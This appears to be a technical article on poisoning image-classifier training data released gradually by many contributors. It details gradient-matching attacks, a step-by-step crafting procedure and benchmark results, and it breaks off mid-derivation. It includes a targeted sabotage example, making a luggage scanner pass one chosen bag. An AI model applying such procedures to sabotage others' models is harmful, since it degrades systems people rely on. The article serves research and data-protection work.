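# Data poisoning when training data arrives gradually from many independent contributors

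## Who alters the data, and in what order they are released

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves badly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the earliest cases to attacks on software that generates signatures for computer worms (2006) and on spam filters (2008). Data owners have since used the same technique for protection, slightly altering their pictures before publishing them so that anyone who trains on them without permission gets a poor model. Most methods, for either purpose, assume that one party holds the entire dataset and can plan all the alterations at once, which is seldom true of data on the internet.

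A typical case is a photo platform where users upload images every day and anyone can view the public pages. A company's software downloads pictures from those pages (this is scraping) and adds them to a collection used to train an image classifier or a face recogniser. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, has collected billions of photographs from Facebook, LinkedIn and other social media sites, according to 404 Media's *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots*. Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří* puts its database at over 60 billion images as of May 2025. The company is now contesting a fine from the UK's data-protection regulator, and Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports its argument that an order to delete data could end its business. Regulators and courts act after the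 scraping has happened, but the platform can act earlier because it controls each picture until release and can alter it then, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*.

The poisoner is whoever alters data before release, and the trainer is whoever collects the released data and trains a model on it. On the photo platform, the poisoner may be the platform itself or a single user. A contributor is a person or organisation that releases part of the data and decides alone whether and how to alter it.

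### How an altered picture changes a model

An image classifier is a function F that takes a picture x and returns a guess at its label. What it returns depends on a long list of numbers θ, its parameters, often many millions of them. Training means finding good values for θ. The trainer picks a loss 𝓛, a number that is large when the guess is far from the correct label y and small when it is close, and then lowers the total loss over the training set by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list, as long as θ, of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Moving every parameter a little way against its entry in that list lowers the loss:

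$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha_k \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_k)$$

where α is the size of the step. The trainer repeats this many thousands of times, usually on small random batches of pictures.

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each picture in a batch adds its own vector to the training step. Because that vector depends on the picture's pixels, someone who can change them can also change, within limits, the direction in which the picture pushes the parameters, even without access to the trainer's computers.

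The perturbation bound, ε, is the largest change that the poisoner may make to any pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and papers usually write the bound as a fraction of that range. At ε = 8/255, a pixel with the value 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses this bound because earlier research found such changes imperceptible. *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes small perturbations a little more cautiously, as "not overly conspicuous", and suggests extra penalties on visible change where the pictures are people's own uploads.

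Choosing the perturbations is a problem with another problem inside it. Write Δᵢ for the change to picture i. The trainer will end up with parameters that fit the altered data:

$$\theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

and the poisoner wants the Δ for which those parameters turn out worst. For a deep network nobody can solve this directly. Each small improvement to Δ would require the poisoner to run the trainer's entire training procedure and then differentiate back through all of it. Poisoners approximate instead, and most approximations rest on a surrogate model, a network that the poisoner trains (or borrows) to stand in for the trainer's unknown one. The poisoner measures on the surrogate how a change of pixels would alter the loss or its gradient. In gradient matching, for example, the poisoner picks perturbations that make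 the training gradient point in a direction chosen in advance.

How closely the surrogate resembles the real model depends on what the poisoner knows. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box when the attacker has little or none. Grey-box covers everything in between, and papers use the word for different amounts of knowledge. For Fowl and colleagues, a grey-box poisoner knows the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and training details such as the choice of optimiser, but not its starting parameters or how the trainer batches the data. In *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), the poisoner knows the architecture but nothing about the training procedure. A grey-box result is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the experimenters assumed. Fowl and colleagues' black-box poisoner knows neither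 the architecture nor the training procedure, which is roughly the position of a photo platform facing an unknown scraper.

### One set of equations, two uses

Availability poisoning aims to lower a model's accuracy on clean data in general. Its yardstick is clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered, held-out examples that the trained model gets right, and the lower that figure, the stronger the poisoning. With 𝒟 for the distribution from which the pictures come, the poisoner seeks

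$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\theta(\Delta)),\, y\big)$$

where the condition under "max" is the perturbation bound. Targeted poisoning aims to change the model's output on a few chosen inputs and leave everything else alone. For one chosen picture xᵗ and a false label yᵃᵈᵛ, the poisoner seeks

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t;\theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big)$$

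with Δᵢ = 0 for every picture outside the poisoner's reach. The trainer's problem, which defines θ(Δ), is the same in both. Only the outer line differs.

Protectors use the availability objective, and many papers call the resulting data unlearnable examples. Saboteurs can use either objective. Geiping and colleagues give a targeted example in which an attacker wants a security system that classifies images of luggage to pass one particular bag as safe. The attacker alters a small part of the training set, and the system appears to work normally until that bag arrives. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) describes a saboteur who degrades the overall performance of a rival's classifier as part of an industrial sabotage campaign. This saboteur and a platform that protects its users' photos solve the same maximisation problem, and the altered files may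 not reveal which of them made the change.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists "unlearnable examples", "availability attacks", "generalization attacks" and "delusive attacks" as names for one technique. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) treats the altered dataset as the defence and an attempt to learn from it as the attack.

Those who alter data differ much more in their aims and access than in the equations they use. A platform can alter every picture on its own pages and keep the clean originals. Its motive need not be its users' privacy. Fowl and colleagues consider a company that trains its own models on the originals and wants to stop competitors from matching those models. An individual user has far less access, and Huang and colleagues assume a protector who can alter only their own portion of the data, only once, and who cannot see the rest of the training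 set or touch the training process. A saboteur also usually reaches only a small part of the dataset (Geiping and colleagues assume less than 1 per cent), but needs to change only one output and can choose which pictures to alter.

Protectors and saboteurs also have different reasons for keeping the perturbation bound ε small. A protector wants a selfie to still serve as a profile picture, while a saboteur wants a human inspector to accept the picture and confirm its label. If the trainer notices the tampering and discards the altered pictures, the saboteur has failed, but the protector has mostly succeeded because nobody trains on them. The protector's main worry is a trainer who can clean the pictures and use them anyway.

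Attackers and protectors also call for opposite assumptions about how much they know of the trainer's model. Security researchers often assume that an attacker knows everything about it, because a system that withstands the best-informed attacker should withstand the others. Zhang and colleagues observe that the black-box case, where the model is unknown, is the demanding one for a protector, who can rarely inspect the service that will process the picture. An alteration that works only against a known model therefore protects very little.

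Poisoning also harms only models that are trained on the poisoned data. A face-recognition service uses a network to turn a face into a vector of numbers, then searches its database for similar vectors. If the company trained that network on other pictures, poisoning the platform's photos does not degrade it, and the service can still index those photos. Fowl and colleagues accept this restriction in their face-recognition experiments, where they try to degrade the network and leave the reference photos unaltered. Methods that hide a face from an already trained recogniser are a separate family.

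### What gradual release makes harder

Everything so far would apply to a poisoner who holds the complete dataset. Fowl and colleagues point out that a social media company often does not hold all the data, and they name three obstacles.

At the start, a poisoner may have too little data to train a good surrogate. A surrogate trained on a few hundred pictures classifies badly, and its gradients depend heavily on which pictures those happen to be. Perturbations computed from it may then change the trainer's model in ways that don't help the poisoner. This problem affects new platforms, and established ones when a new kind of picture becomes popular. Some methods need more than a good surrogate. Huang and colleagues alternate between updating a network and updating the perturbations. Although they describe a protector with only a portion of the data, their main experiments mostly use the entire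 training set to compute a separate perturbation for each picture. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) object that companies that acquire data sequentially cannot meet that requirement. A poisoner can borrow data from elsewhere, and Huang and colleagues propose matching each class with the nearest class in an outside dataset, though how similar the two are will vary.

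The poisoner must also alter each item before later items exist. Someone who posts a photo on Monday expects it to appear that day, and a scraper may copy it within the hour. If the platform computes a better perturbation on Friday, it can replace the file on its own page but not the scraper's copy. A poisoner who has the whole dataset can adjust all the perturbations together (joint crafting), so that one picture's gradient makes up for what another's lacks. In a stream, the poisoner can fit each new perturbation only to earlier ones, and must compute the earliest with the weakest surrogate. Holding uploads back until a batch has built up would help, but users may not tolerate the delay.

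Finally, contributors may be unable to coordinate. If users alter photos on their own phones, each user sees only a small part of the eventual dataset. They may use different surrogate models and different perturbation bounds, and nobody can compute the gradient over the whole dataset. Pooling the clean originals would solve the technical problem, but users would have to share the photos they want to keep private. They are left with independent crafting, in which each perturbation is optimised without reference to any other example. Some users will also alter nothing, which lowers coverage, the share of the trainer's dataset that anyone has altered.

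These obstacles do not always occur together. The platform that processes daily uploads has to work in sequence, but it has no difficulty with coordination because it makes all the changes itself. For a hundred photographers with finished archives, all the pictures already exist, but no one person can see them all. An experiment that gives the poisoner a small surrogate but lets it optimise a thousand pictures at once tests the shortage of data, but not the need to work in sequence or to coordinate.

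### Training afterwards and training all along

Fowl and colleagues call their adaptation to gradual release "online modification". The word describes the poisoner's side only. In their experiments the trainer waits until the altered set is complete and then trains a new, randomly initialised network on all of it. Elsewhere in machine learning, "online" ordinarily describes the trainer: the model itself changes as the data come in. Wang and Chaudhuri study a simple classifier with parameters w that learns by online gradient descent. When example (xₜ, yₜ) arrives, the trainer updates

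$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\big(\nabla \ell(w_t,(x_t,y_t)) + \nabla\Omega(w_t)\big)$$

where ℓ is the loss on that one example, Ω is a penalty on extreme parameter values and ηₜ is a step size that typically shrinks over time.

Data can arrive gradually whether the trainer waits to collect it all or updates the model as each example arrives, but the poisoner's options differ. A trainer who waits will normally shuffle the collection and pass through it many times, so the date of an upload does not change its effect. In online training, changing one example alters the next set of parameters and, through them, every later set. An example's position in the stream therefore matters, and a poisoner who can make only a limited number of changes can choose when to make them.

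The online poisoner may also get feedback. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) assume the attacker can see the current model and the current data item. The attacker replaces the item, sees how the model changes, and plans the next replacement accordingly. The paper cites e-commerce, where user-generated data reach the learner in sequence. A photo platform gets no such feedback from a scraper whose model does not yet exist.

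Whether the attacker knows future data is separate from whether the model updates. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the entire stream in advance, including its order. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard call such an attacker clairvoyant; the attacker in their own work knows neither the items to come nor the distribution that produces them. An "online" attack that assumes a clairvoyant attacker therefore assumes more knowledge than the photo platform has, because the platform cannot see next week's uploads.

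The measure of an attack's success also depends on which models the trainer uses. In Wang and Chaudhuri's semi-online setting, the trainer uses only the final model, so only that model counts. In their fully-online setting, the attacker's score is summed over every intermediate model, which would suit an attack on a tool that predicts share prices while it learns from them.

Real trainers can fall between the two cases. A company that scrapes continuously and retrains from scratch every month on everything collected so far is still training after collection. If it instead keeps last month's model and trains it further on only the new pictures, the order of release matters again, at least from one month to the next.

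## Crafting perturbations by gradient matching when the whole dataset is at hand

A poisoner who has every image before release can train the surrogate on the entire clean dataset, compute gradients over all of it and adjust all the perturbations together. Most methods for gradual release are simplified versions of this procedure, so its results are the baseline for judging how much worse they perform.

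### Why the two-level problem resists a direct solution

The poisoner wants perturbations that maximise the clean loss of whatever model results from training on them. This is a bilevel problem, because the trainer's minimisation (the lower level) sits inside the poisoner's maximisation (the upper level). For some simple models, the poisoner can replace the lower level with an equation. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so a parameter vector minimises the loss exactly when the gradient there is zero. The poisoner can then solve an ordinary optimisation problem with "the gradient is zero" as a constraint. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) starts this way, for an attacker who adds invented examples to the training set. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that early poisoning work on classical models depended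 on solving the trainer's problem exactly.

Deep networks don't allow this. Their loss is not convex, many parameter vectors make the gradient zero or nearly zero, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting values and the order of the batches. The poisoner therefore has to follow the training run. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. Training on it in batches of 128 for 40 epochs (complete passes through the data) takes about 15,600 parameter updates, and the poisoner would have to differentiate through all of them for every small change to the pixels. Even then, the result would hold for only one random start and one shuffling of the data.

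Several groups tried to shorten the calculation. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, retraced the training steps in reverse to reduce the computation needed for differentiation, but this remained ineffective against deep networks. *MetaPoison* (2020) differentiates through only two updates and compensates by averaging over 24 surrogates. With 60 rounds of adjustment, each altered picture requires 5,760 forward and backward passes. Geiping and colleagues put the total computation at the equivalent of 8,893 epochs of ordinary training. The computation remains demanding even on small datasets. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) runs its poisoning test on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, and still has to work in batches.

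### Imitating a picture that the attacker cannot insert

*Witches' Brew* avoids differentiating through training altogether. Consider the attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag. With unlimited access, the attacker would add a picture of the bag to the training set with the label "safe". Its gradient would then enter the training steps and pull the model towards the false answer. The attacker in Geiping and colleagues' scenario cannot add that picture, but can slightly alter P other pictures so that their average gradient resembles the missing one:

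$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t;\theta), y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big) \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta), y_i\big)$$

The left side is the target gradient and the right side is the crafting gradient. If the two agree at every θ that training passes through, a trainer who lowers the loss on the altered pictures also lowers the loss on the false label. The lengths of gradients vary enormously during training, though, so Geiping and colleagues match only their directions. They measure agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The attacker trains one clean network, freezes its parameters and adjusts the pixels to raise the cosine. (For small, thin networks, matching length as well as direction worked better.)

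A short calculation explains why direction is enough. Write 𝓛ₐ for the loss on the false label and g for the gradient that the trainer follows. One training step of size α changes 𝓛ₐ by approximately

$$-\alpha \,\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}_a, g\rangle = -\alpha\, \|\nabla\mathcal{L}_a\|\,\|g\| \cos\gamma$$

where γ is the angle between the two gradients. Whenever the cosine is positive, a small enough step lowers the attacker's loss. The proof in *Witches' Brew* also covers the error in this approximation. If M bounds how quickly ∇𝓛ₐ can change as the parameters move, the attacker's loss falls as long as

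$$\alpha M < \frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_a\|}{\|g\|}\cos\gamma$$

The argument holds only if the cosine stays positive at nearly every step of the trainer's run, but the attacker has raised it only at the parameters of the finished surrogate. Alignment there does not guarantee alignment throughout the trainer's run. Geiping and colleagues therefore tracked the cosine while training a clean and a poisoned network. It was positive for both in the first phase, but stayed positive to the end only for the poisoned network.

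In tests on CIFAR-10, the attack altered 1 per cent of the training pictures at a bound of 16/255, and newly trained networks then put the target picture in the attacker's chosen class 90 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 per cent for *MetaPoison*. On ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures in 1,000 classes, altering 0.05 per cent of them at 8/255 succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Crafting the ImageNet perturbations took less than four GPU-hours, while *MetaPoison* would have needed an estimated 500 GPU-days. The attack was weaker against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose model the attacker did not know. Even at 32/255, the false label came first in only one of five runs, though it was among the top five guesses in all of them. Gradient matching remains a standard test case, and *SAGE* (2026) uses it as one of the attacks for evaluating a method of cleaning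 training data.

### From one target picture to all of them

A protector wants the model to fail on every clean picture, and running thousands of targeted attacks at once won't do that. Some targeted attacks alter up to 10 per cent of the training data to get a single picture misclassified, and they often fail with more than a few targets, as Fowl and colleagues point out. Fowl and colleagues kept the matching procedure but changed the target gradient.

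An obvious candidate is the ordinary training gradient on the clean data with its sign reversed, since following it would undo what the surrogate has learned. The trouble is that a trained surrogate already fits most of its training pictures, and a picture that the network fits well has almost no gradient left. To see this, let z be the list of scores that the network gives to the classes, and let p be the probabilities obtained from them by the usual softmax formula, $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The ordinary loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Fowl and colleagues use a "reverse" cross-entropy for the target:

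$$\mathcal{L}' = -\log(1-p_y)$$

This loss is large when the network is confident of the right answer, so lowering it drives the network away from that answer. The softmax formula gives $\partial p_y/\partial z_y = p_y(1-p_y)$, and the chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_y}\big(-\log p_y\big) = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_y}\big(-\log(1-p_y)\big) = p_y$$

For an image that the surrogate classifies correctly with probability 0.99, the derivative of the ordinary loss is −0.01 and that of the reverse loss is 0.99. So the reverse loss still gives a usable gradient on examples the surrogate has already learned.

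The same calculation for the scores of the wrong classes shows that, for any single picture, the reverse gradient equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by −p_y/(1−p_y). The two gradients point in opposite directions, so the choice of loss matters only when the poisoner sums the gradients of many pictures. Suppose the surrogate gives one picture's correct class a probability of 0.2 and another's 0.99. With a sign-reversed ordinary gradient, the derivative for the badly fitted picture is 80 times as large as that for the well-fitted one, and a few hard pictures could dominate the target. With the reverse loss, the derivatives are 0.2 and 0.99, which gives most of the weight to pictures that the model currently gets right and the poisoner wants it to get wrong.

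*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the name "reverse cross-entropy" for a different loss, which compares the network's output with a label vector that assigns zero to the true class and equal shares to all the others.

With S for the clean dataset, the target gradient T and the crafting gradient G are

$$T = \nabla_\theta \sum_{i\in S} \mathcal{L}'\big(F(x_i;\theta),y_i\big), \qquad G(\Delta) = \nabla_\theta \sum_{i\in S} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

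and the poisoner minimises the alignment loss

$$\mathcal{A}(\Delta,\theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle T, G(\Delta)\rangle}{\|T\|\,\|G(\Delta)\|}$$

The attacker computes the target gradient on clean pictures using the reverse loss, then computes the crafting gradient on altered pictures using the ordinary loss, because the trainer will use that loss.

For example, suppose a network has only two parameters and T = (3, 4), which has length 5. Two unaltered pictures contribute gradients of (−2, 0) and (0, −3), which add up to (−2, −3). The inner product with T is −18 and the length of the sum is 3.61, so the cosine is −18/(5 × 3.61) ≈ −0.998 and the alignment loss is about 2, nearly its maximum. Ordinary training on these pictures therefore works directly against the poisoner. If perturbations change the two gradients to (4, 0) and (0, 4), their individual cosines with T are only 0.6 and 0.8. But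 their sum, (4, 4), has an inner product of 28 with T and a length of 5.66, which gives a cosine of 0.99 and an alignment loss of 0.01. The sum is better aligned because the errors in the two gradients offset each other, as joint crafting is meant to allow. Multiplying both gradients by ten would leave the alignment loss unchanged.

### The procedure step by step

For CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues proceed as follows:

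1. Train a surrogate on the clean data for 40 epochs and freeze its parameters. They use ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier.
2. Compute the target gradient once, over the whole clean training set.
3. Give every picture a random starting perturbation within the bound ε.
4. Apply random data augmentation to the altered pictures, such as small shifts, crops and mirror flips.
5. Compute the alignment loss and its derivative with respect to every pixel of every perturbation.
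6. Move each pixel by a step of "signed Adam", a version of a standard optimiser that uses the sign of the derivative and ignores its size.
7. Project the result back into the permitted range, which means cutting any change larger than ε down to ε.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 for 240 rounds, then return to step 3 with a new random start. After eight such restarts, keep the set of perturbations with the lowest alignment loss.

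Step 5 involves differentiating twice, because the crafting gradient is already a derivative with respect to the network's parameters and the poisoner must then differentiate it with respect to the pixels. This still takes far less computation than differentiating through a training run, since the parameters stay fixed.

Trainers routinely augment their images by shifting, cropping and flipping them, and a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions may not survive. Geiping and colleagues found that their targeted poisoning attack succeeded every time when nobody augmented the data, but only 32.5 per cent of the time when the trainer alone did. When the poisoner also augmented the data while crafting the perturbations, the attack succeeded 91.25 per cent of the time.

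The signed updates push most pixels to the limit of the permitted range, so with a bound of 8/255, almost every pixel changes by about 8 on the 0-255 scale. The poisoner chooses among restarts using only the surrogate's alignment loss, and never trains a test model to see which set of perturbations does the most harm, although a poisoner who holds all the data could.

In the workshop version of the paper, Fowl and colleagues give typical running times on GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. Training the surrogate on CIFAR-10 took 12.5 minutes on four cards. Crafting perturbations for all 50,000 images took 140 minutes per restart, or almost 19 hours for eight restarts. A batch of 25,000 ImageNet images took just under 17 hours, or about 2.4 seconds per image. At that rate, processing all of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images one batch after another would take about five weeks.

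### Results when the poisoner alters every picture

In these experiments coverage is 100 per cent, so the trainer has no clean pictures. Fowl and colleagues trained a new, randomly initialised ResNet-18 on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures and measured its clean test accuracy. In the grey-box test, where the trainer used the same architecture and training framework as the surrogate, accuracy fell from 93.16 to 36.83 per cent at a bound of 8/255. Fixed random noise of the same maximum size lowered it only to 90.52 per cent, so the damage comes almost entirely from the pattern of the perturbations rather than their size. TensorClog, an earlier method designed to make the training gradients vanish, lowered accuracy to 84.24 per cent. Its designers built it for an easier setting, in which part of the trainer's network is known and frozen, and Fowl and colleagues re-implemented its objective within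 their own procedure.

The black-box test used training code from a popular public repository to train five architectures on perturbations crafted with ResNet-18. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent; random guessing would score 10.

| Trainer's network | Clean data | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 90.76 | 66.58 | 48.27 | 31.86 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.16 | 68.15 | 55.34 | 43.14 |
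| GoogLeNet | 93.87 | 71.02 | 55.49 | 45.37 |
| DenseNet121 | 93.80 | 70.12 | 49.23 | 38.51 |
| MobileNetV2 | 91.10 | 66.71 | 51.03 | 39.19 |

The perturbations lower the accuracy of all five networks, which matters because a platform cannot know what a scraper will train. Using the same architecture as the surrogate, ResNet-18, didn't make the trainer more vulnerable, since ResNet-18 kept more of its accuracy at 8/255 than three of the other four networks. But a model that is right half the time on a ten-class task has still learned a good deal. Although it may be useless to a competitor, it would disappoint users who hoped that no model could learn from their photos.

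In a grey-box test on ImageNet, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained for 40 epochs fell from 65.70 per cent to 37.58 per cent with perturbations of up to 8/255, and to 27.49 per cent with perturbations of up to 16/255. Fowl and colleagues describe the larger fall as more than 58 per cent, which is relative to the starting accuracy and equals 38 percentage points.

The ImageNet experiment also fell short of a whole-dataset attack, because memory limits forced Fowl and colleagues to craft perturbations in batches of 25,000 pictures and estimate a new target gradient for each batch. Each batch held at most about 2.5 per cent of the data, and perturbations in one batch could not compensate for errors in another. The attack still cut accuracy by more than 28 points at 8/255, which is encouraging for anyone who has to release data in instalments. However, the surrogate was a publicly available network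 trained on all of ImageNet, and a new platform may have no comparable network for its own kind of picture.

Face recognition was harder to poison. Fowl and colleagues trained a network on altered photographs of 8,806 celebrities and tested it on 1,000 other people. Perturbations of 8/255 lowered identification accuracy from 91.02 to 85.54 per cent, and perturbations of 16/255 lowered it to 61.53 per cent. They crafted these perturbations with only one restart and 50 rounds, which may partly explain the weaker effect. Using a larger surrogate, ResNet-50, lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 79.53 per cent for the same ResNet-18 trainer.

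### Five baseline figures for the same attack

Fowl and colleagues report five figures for what is nominally one attack, joint gradient matching on all of CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 36.83 per cent is the strongest. Four of the figures come from their March 2021 paper and one from its June 2021 successor, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*.

| Clean test accuracy (%) | Where the figure serves as a baseline | How the trainer's model learned |
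|---|---|---|
| 36.83 ± 1.94 | Comparison with noise and TensorClog | Same framework as the surrogate |
| 44.82 | Tests of defences and of visibility penalties | Same framework as the surrogate |
| 55.34 ± 0.80 | Comparison of architectures | Public repository, 50 epochs, smoothly falling step size |
| 46.66 | Tests with small samples | Public repository, 50 epochs, smoothly falling step size |
| 53.67 | Comparison in the June 2021 paper | Code adapted from the public repository, 100 epochs, three drops in step size |

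Some of the spread arises because training with different code, a different schedule of step sizes or twice as many epochs produces a different model. But the first two rows share a training framework and differ by 8 points, and the third and fourth rows also share one and differ by almost 9. The March paper does not explain either gap, and both are too large to be accounted for by the ± values, which are standard errors. The cause might be a fresh set of perturbations, since each crafting run starts at random, or some setting that changed between experiments.

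The discrepancy most affects the comparison between grey-box and black-box attacks. Not knowing the trainer's procedure weakens the attack by 18.5 points if the correct figures are 36.83 and 55.34, but by less than 2 if they are 44.82 and 46.66. The clean baselines don't resolve this, because the March paper gives 93.16 ± 0.08 for a clean ResNet-18 under both procedures, which suggests that both figures came from one experiment. The June paper gives a clean baseline of 94.56 per cent, but its figures for noise and TensorClog are identical to the March grey-box figures, so Fowl and colleagues seem to have combined results from different training setups in a single table.

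A difference of less than about 9 points between two of these tables is therefore no evidence of an effect. Comparisons within one table are safer, though a small gap can still mislead if each row comes from a single set of perturbations. For example, Fowl and colleagues added terms to the alignment loss that penalise conspicuous changes, and compared the results with the 44.82 per cent baseline. A penalty on the overall size of the perturbation raised the trained model's accuracy to 69.8 per cent, a loss of protection far too large to dismiss as noise. A penalty on changes to the picture's visible structure raised it to 51.09 per cent, but this increase of about 6 points is smaller than the gap between two runs of the attack with no penalty, so it may be noise.

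These results all date from 2021, and stronger methods followed within months. In the June paper, Fowl and colleagues replaced gradient matching with a simpler technique, adversarial poisoning. It reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25 per cent on CIFAR-10 at the same bound, and to 1.57 per cent on ImageNet, where gradient matching had reduced it to 37.58 per cent. Work on new methods continues, and *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a fall in accuracy from about 95 to 28.12 per cent on CIFAR-10.

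## Estimating the target gradient from a small sample, and what a poor estimate costs

In the whole-dataset attack on CIFAR-10, the poisoner computes the target gradient from all 50,000 clean pictures, using a surrogate trained on those same pictures. A platform in its first month may have only 2,000 pictures, and a single user 200. Both can run the same procedure, but their target gradients will point in somewhat different directions from the whole-dataset gradient. How much this weakens the protection depends on where the error comes from.

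Suppose the poisoner has a good surrogate that someone else trained, and keeps its parameters fixed. Two small random samples of pictures will give different average gradients on it. This difference is sampling noise, and it shrinks as the samples grow. If the poisoner also has to train the surrogate on the small sample, the surrogate will be worse, which changes every gradient computed on it, however many pictures are averaged. A contributor's pictures are also seldom a random sample. Someone with 400 photographs of one face can estimate the gradient for that face quite accurately, but it may be a poor guide to the gradient for everyone's faces. That error is bias, and another 400 photographs of the same face won't reduce it.

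Sampling noise is mainly a problem for availability poisoning, where a protector needs both a good surrogate and a large sample. An attacker with a single target needs a good surrogate but not a large sample. For example, an attacker who wants one bag to pass a luggage scanner computes the target gradient from a picture of that bag. No other picture matters, so there is no larger population to estimate, and the gradient is exact for whatever surrogate the attacker uses.

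### How far a random sample strays

Write gᵢ for the gradient of the reverse loss on picture i at the surrogate's frozen parameters, and μ for the average of this gradient over all pictures of the kind that the trainer will collect. The poisoner wants the direction of μ, but has only n pictures and must use their average:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

(The target gradient T is a sum, not an average, but dividing by n changes only its length, which the alignment loss ignores.) Let v be the average squared distance between a single picture's gradient and μ, which equals the variance summed over all the parameters. If the n pictures are independent random draws, their errors partly cancel, and the expected squared distance between the estimate and μ is only v/n. Then

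$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle \hat\mu, \mu\rangle = \|\mu\|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

So the estimate is correct on average along μ, but it is too long, because the noise adds length in other directions. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives the approximate cosine:

$$\cos(\hat\mu,\mu) \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+v/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+B/n}}, \qquad B=\frac{v}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

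B is the number of pictures at which the noise in the average has the same length as the signal, and at that point the cosine is 0.71.

The formula replaces random quantities with their averages. This is reasonable when the noise is spread over very many of the network's millions of parameters, because almost none of it then lies along μ. If much of the noise lay along μ, the cosine from a small sample could vary widely between draws.

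If B = 1,000, for example, a sample of 100 pictures gives a cosine of about 0.30, so the estimate is 72 degrees off. The cosine rises to about 0.85 (32 degrees) with 2,500 pictures, 0.91 (24 degrees) with 5,000 and 0.99 (8 degrees) with 50,000. Going from 100 pictures to 5,000 improves the estimate far more than going from 5,000 to 50,000.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) calls the same ratio the simple noise scale and uses it to predict the batch size beyond which larger batches mostly waste computation. On CIFAR-10, the measured noise scale was 400 at the start of training and averaged 2,000 over the run. On ImageNet the figures were 4,000 and 30,000, and late in training the noise scale rose to hundreds of thousands and even millions. The table applies the formula to some of these values and, for comparison, to the illustrative one.

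| B | n = 100 | n = 2,500 | n = 5,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (CIFAR-10, start) | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 (illustrative) | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 (CIFAR-10, average) | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 30,000 (ImageNet, average) | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

These values give only a rough idea of B for a poisoner. McCandlish and colleagues measured B for the ordinary training loss, where it grows as the network improves because the average gradient shrinks more than the noise does. A poisoner freezes the surrogate at the end of training, when this B is largest. But the target gradient uses the reverse loss, which still gives a strong gradient on pictures the network has learned, so its B could be much smaller, though Fowl and colleagues do not report it.

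A poisoner could measure it without knowing μ, by splitting the sample into two random halves and computing the cosine r between their average gradients. Both halves are noisy, so r understates the quality of the full sample, and the formula above gives the correction:

$$\cos(\hat\mu,\mu) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

With B = 1,000 and 5,000 pictures, the gradients from the two halves would have a cosine of about 0.71, and the correction gives 0.91 for the whole sample. McCandlish and colleagues use a related method that compares the squared length of the average gradient for small and large batches. They average over many batches because a single comparison is noisy. Both tests detect only sampling noise, so two halves of a collection of one person's photographs may agree almost perfectly even if the collection is unrepresentative.

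### When the matching is imperfect too

Even with an exact target gradient, the poisoner never matches it exactly, because the perturbation bound limits what each picture can contribute. The crafting gradient then has two errors relative to the true target direction. Let α be the angle between the true direction and the estimate, and β the angle between the estimate and the crafting gradient. The cosine between the crafting gradient and the true direction is

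$$\cos\gamma = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta\cos\varphi$$

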